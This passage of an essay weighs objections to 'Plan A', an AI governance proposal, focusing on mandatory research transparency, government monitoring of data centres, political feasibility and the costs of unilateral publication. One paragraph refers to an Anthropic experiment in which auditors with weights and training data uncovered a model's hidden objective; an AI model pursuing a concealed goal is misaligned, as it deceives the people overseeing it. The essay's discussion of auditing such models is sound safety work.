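Séb Krier, an AI lab employee and former UK government official, published nine objections to Plan A. The group answered them in *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*. They disagree partly about economics and the nature of advanced AI, but Krier also attacks the case for transparency.

He argues that states have caused more of history's horrors than companies have, and that Plan A would give governments tools of repression, including monitoring devices in data centres and the power to shut down most training. The group replies that an American president can already commandeer a company's production or block a model with export controls, and that publication would let the public see what the government can see. One reader answered that a president who tries this today suffers political damage and may lose in court.

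Krier is right that routine monitoring would give governments more power. But filtered transparency and algorithmic security need the same monitors, so his point is an objection to the agreement, not to publishing research. If governments are going to watch the data centres anyway, citizens are probably safer if they can watch too. Krier points out that the Chinese state does not usually let the public scrutinise its regulators, so this protection would be weaker there.

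Customers' privacy is a separate problem. *Is it Actually a Deal?* warns that governments could physically tap most of the computers that run AI for the public, while the public would see only the research. The group says Plan A could work with much stronger privacy rules, but a government that wanted to read people's conversations could agree to the inspections and ignore the rules.

Krier also objects that compulsory publication would weaken property rights and discourage companies from looking for better algorithms. The group agrees about the effect on innovation but calls it "a feature, not a bug", which is consistent with Plan A's aim of slowing algorithmic progress. A government that wants faster AI progress would therefore see one of the proposal's main benefits as a drawback.

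Krier cites Epoch AI's finding that algorithms have become less important relative to computing power since about 2018. If so, publishing algorithms would teach the public less, but it would also give less away.

His last complaint about transparency is that the group presents Plan A as close to mandatory open source while banning open weights. The group replied that the main benefit of open-source software is that users can check it, and that training code and data are easier to check than billions of weights. A reader disagreed, saying he would rather have the weights if he had to audit a model today, because researchers have better tools for examining them. A member of the group then conceded that its reply had been somewhat misleading, since most of the training data would be in the opaque database, where only AI systems could examine it fully.

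The successful auditors in Anthropic's experiment had both the weights and the training data. Under Plan A, the public could run experiments on the models but would not have direct access to either. A few trusted inspectors with full access might therefore find a hidden objective that thousands of outsiders missed.

### Would companies and governments accept it?

Cotra is sympathetic to the idea but doubts it will happen. She thinks total transparency would make AI much simpler to govern, and that anything less would make it harder to know whether powerful systems deserve trust. But she calls it "a very tall order", because it would eliminate extremely valuable trade secrets and require the United States to give up much of its lead over China. She expects a more limited system that relies on outside auditors, which METR is trying to develop.

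Kokotajlo largely agrees about the odds. He and his co-authors put the chance of Plan A, or something like it, at 5% to 20%, and he thinks total research transparency is probably its least likely part. He pushed for it because he didn't trust the auditors, while some of his co-authors considered it nice to have but thought ordinary auditing would probably be enough.

Even a determined president could not impose the proposal alone. Friedman points out in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that private companies own the laboratories and data centres, Congress controls legislation and spending, courts decide property claims, and the Senate must consent to formal treaties. Companies with valuable secrets could fight the plan at each of these points. These obstacles make it risky to postpone more modest measures while waiting for this one, though they don't show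 that the proposal is wrong.

### Publishing without the agreement

Even without a deal, the United States would get some of the benefits if it forced its own companies to publish everything. American voters and courts could see how companies trained their models, more people could do safety research, and American companies would have less reason to race one another for new algorithms.

The drawbacks would be much greater, however. Foreign developers could use the published methods on all their chips, rather than only on the few they had hidden. Suppose that developers outside the rules owned 15% of the world's chips instead of 1.5%. The public projects would then have 5.7 times as much computing power as those developers, rather than 66 times as much. At RAND's rate of algorithmic progress, 1.6 years of better algorithms would make up the difference, compared with 3.8 years under the agreement.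 Those developers would also be free to release the weights of their models or keep their own discoveries secret.

Kokotajlo assumes that Chinese intelligence has already deeply penetrated the American companies. If it has, the Chinese government would learn little from publication. But publication would also make the companies' secrets available to every open-weight developer, criminal group and smaller state, which wouldn't automatically get them from spies.

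He now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then ask China to do the same, partly because China would take the request more seriously. For example, a law could require companies to use 80% of their computing power to serve customers and 20% for research and training. Officials could check this without learning any algorithms. If full transparency proves politically impossible, he would be very happy with independent auditors who could check a company's answers against its own records.

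One of his colleagues has also said that Plan A could work with a weaker version of total transparency. Total transparency depends much more heavily on Plan A than Plan A does on it, because the agreement's controls on chips and algorithms limit the damage from leaks. Governments would therefore be wise to have those controls working before requiring companies to publish their methods.
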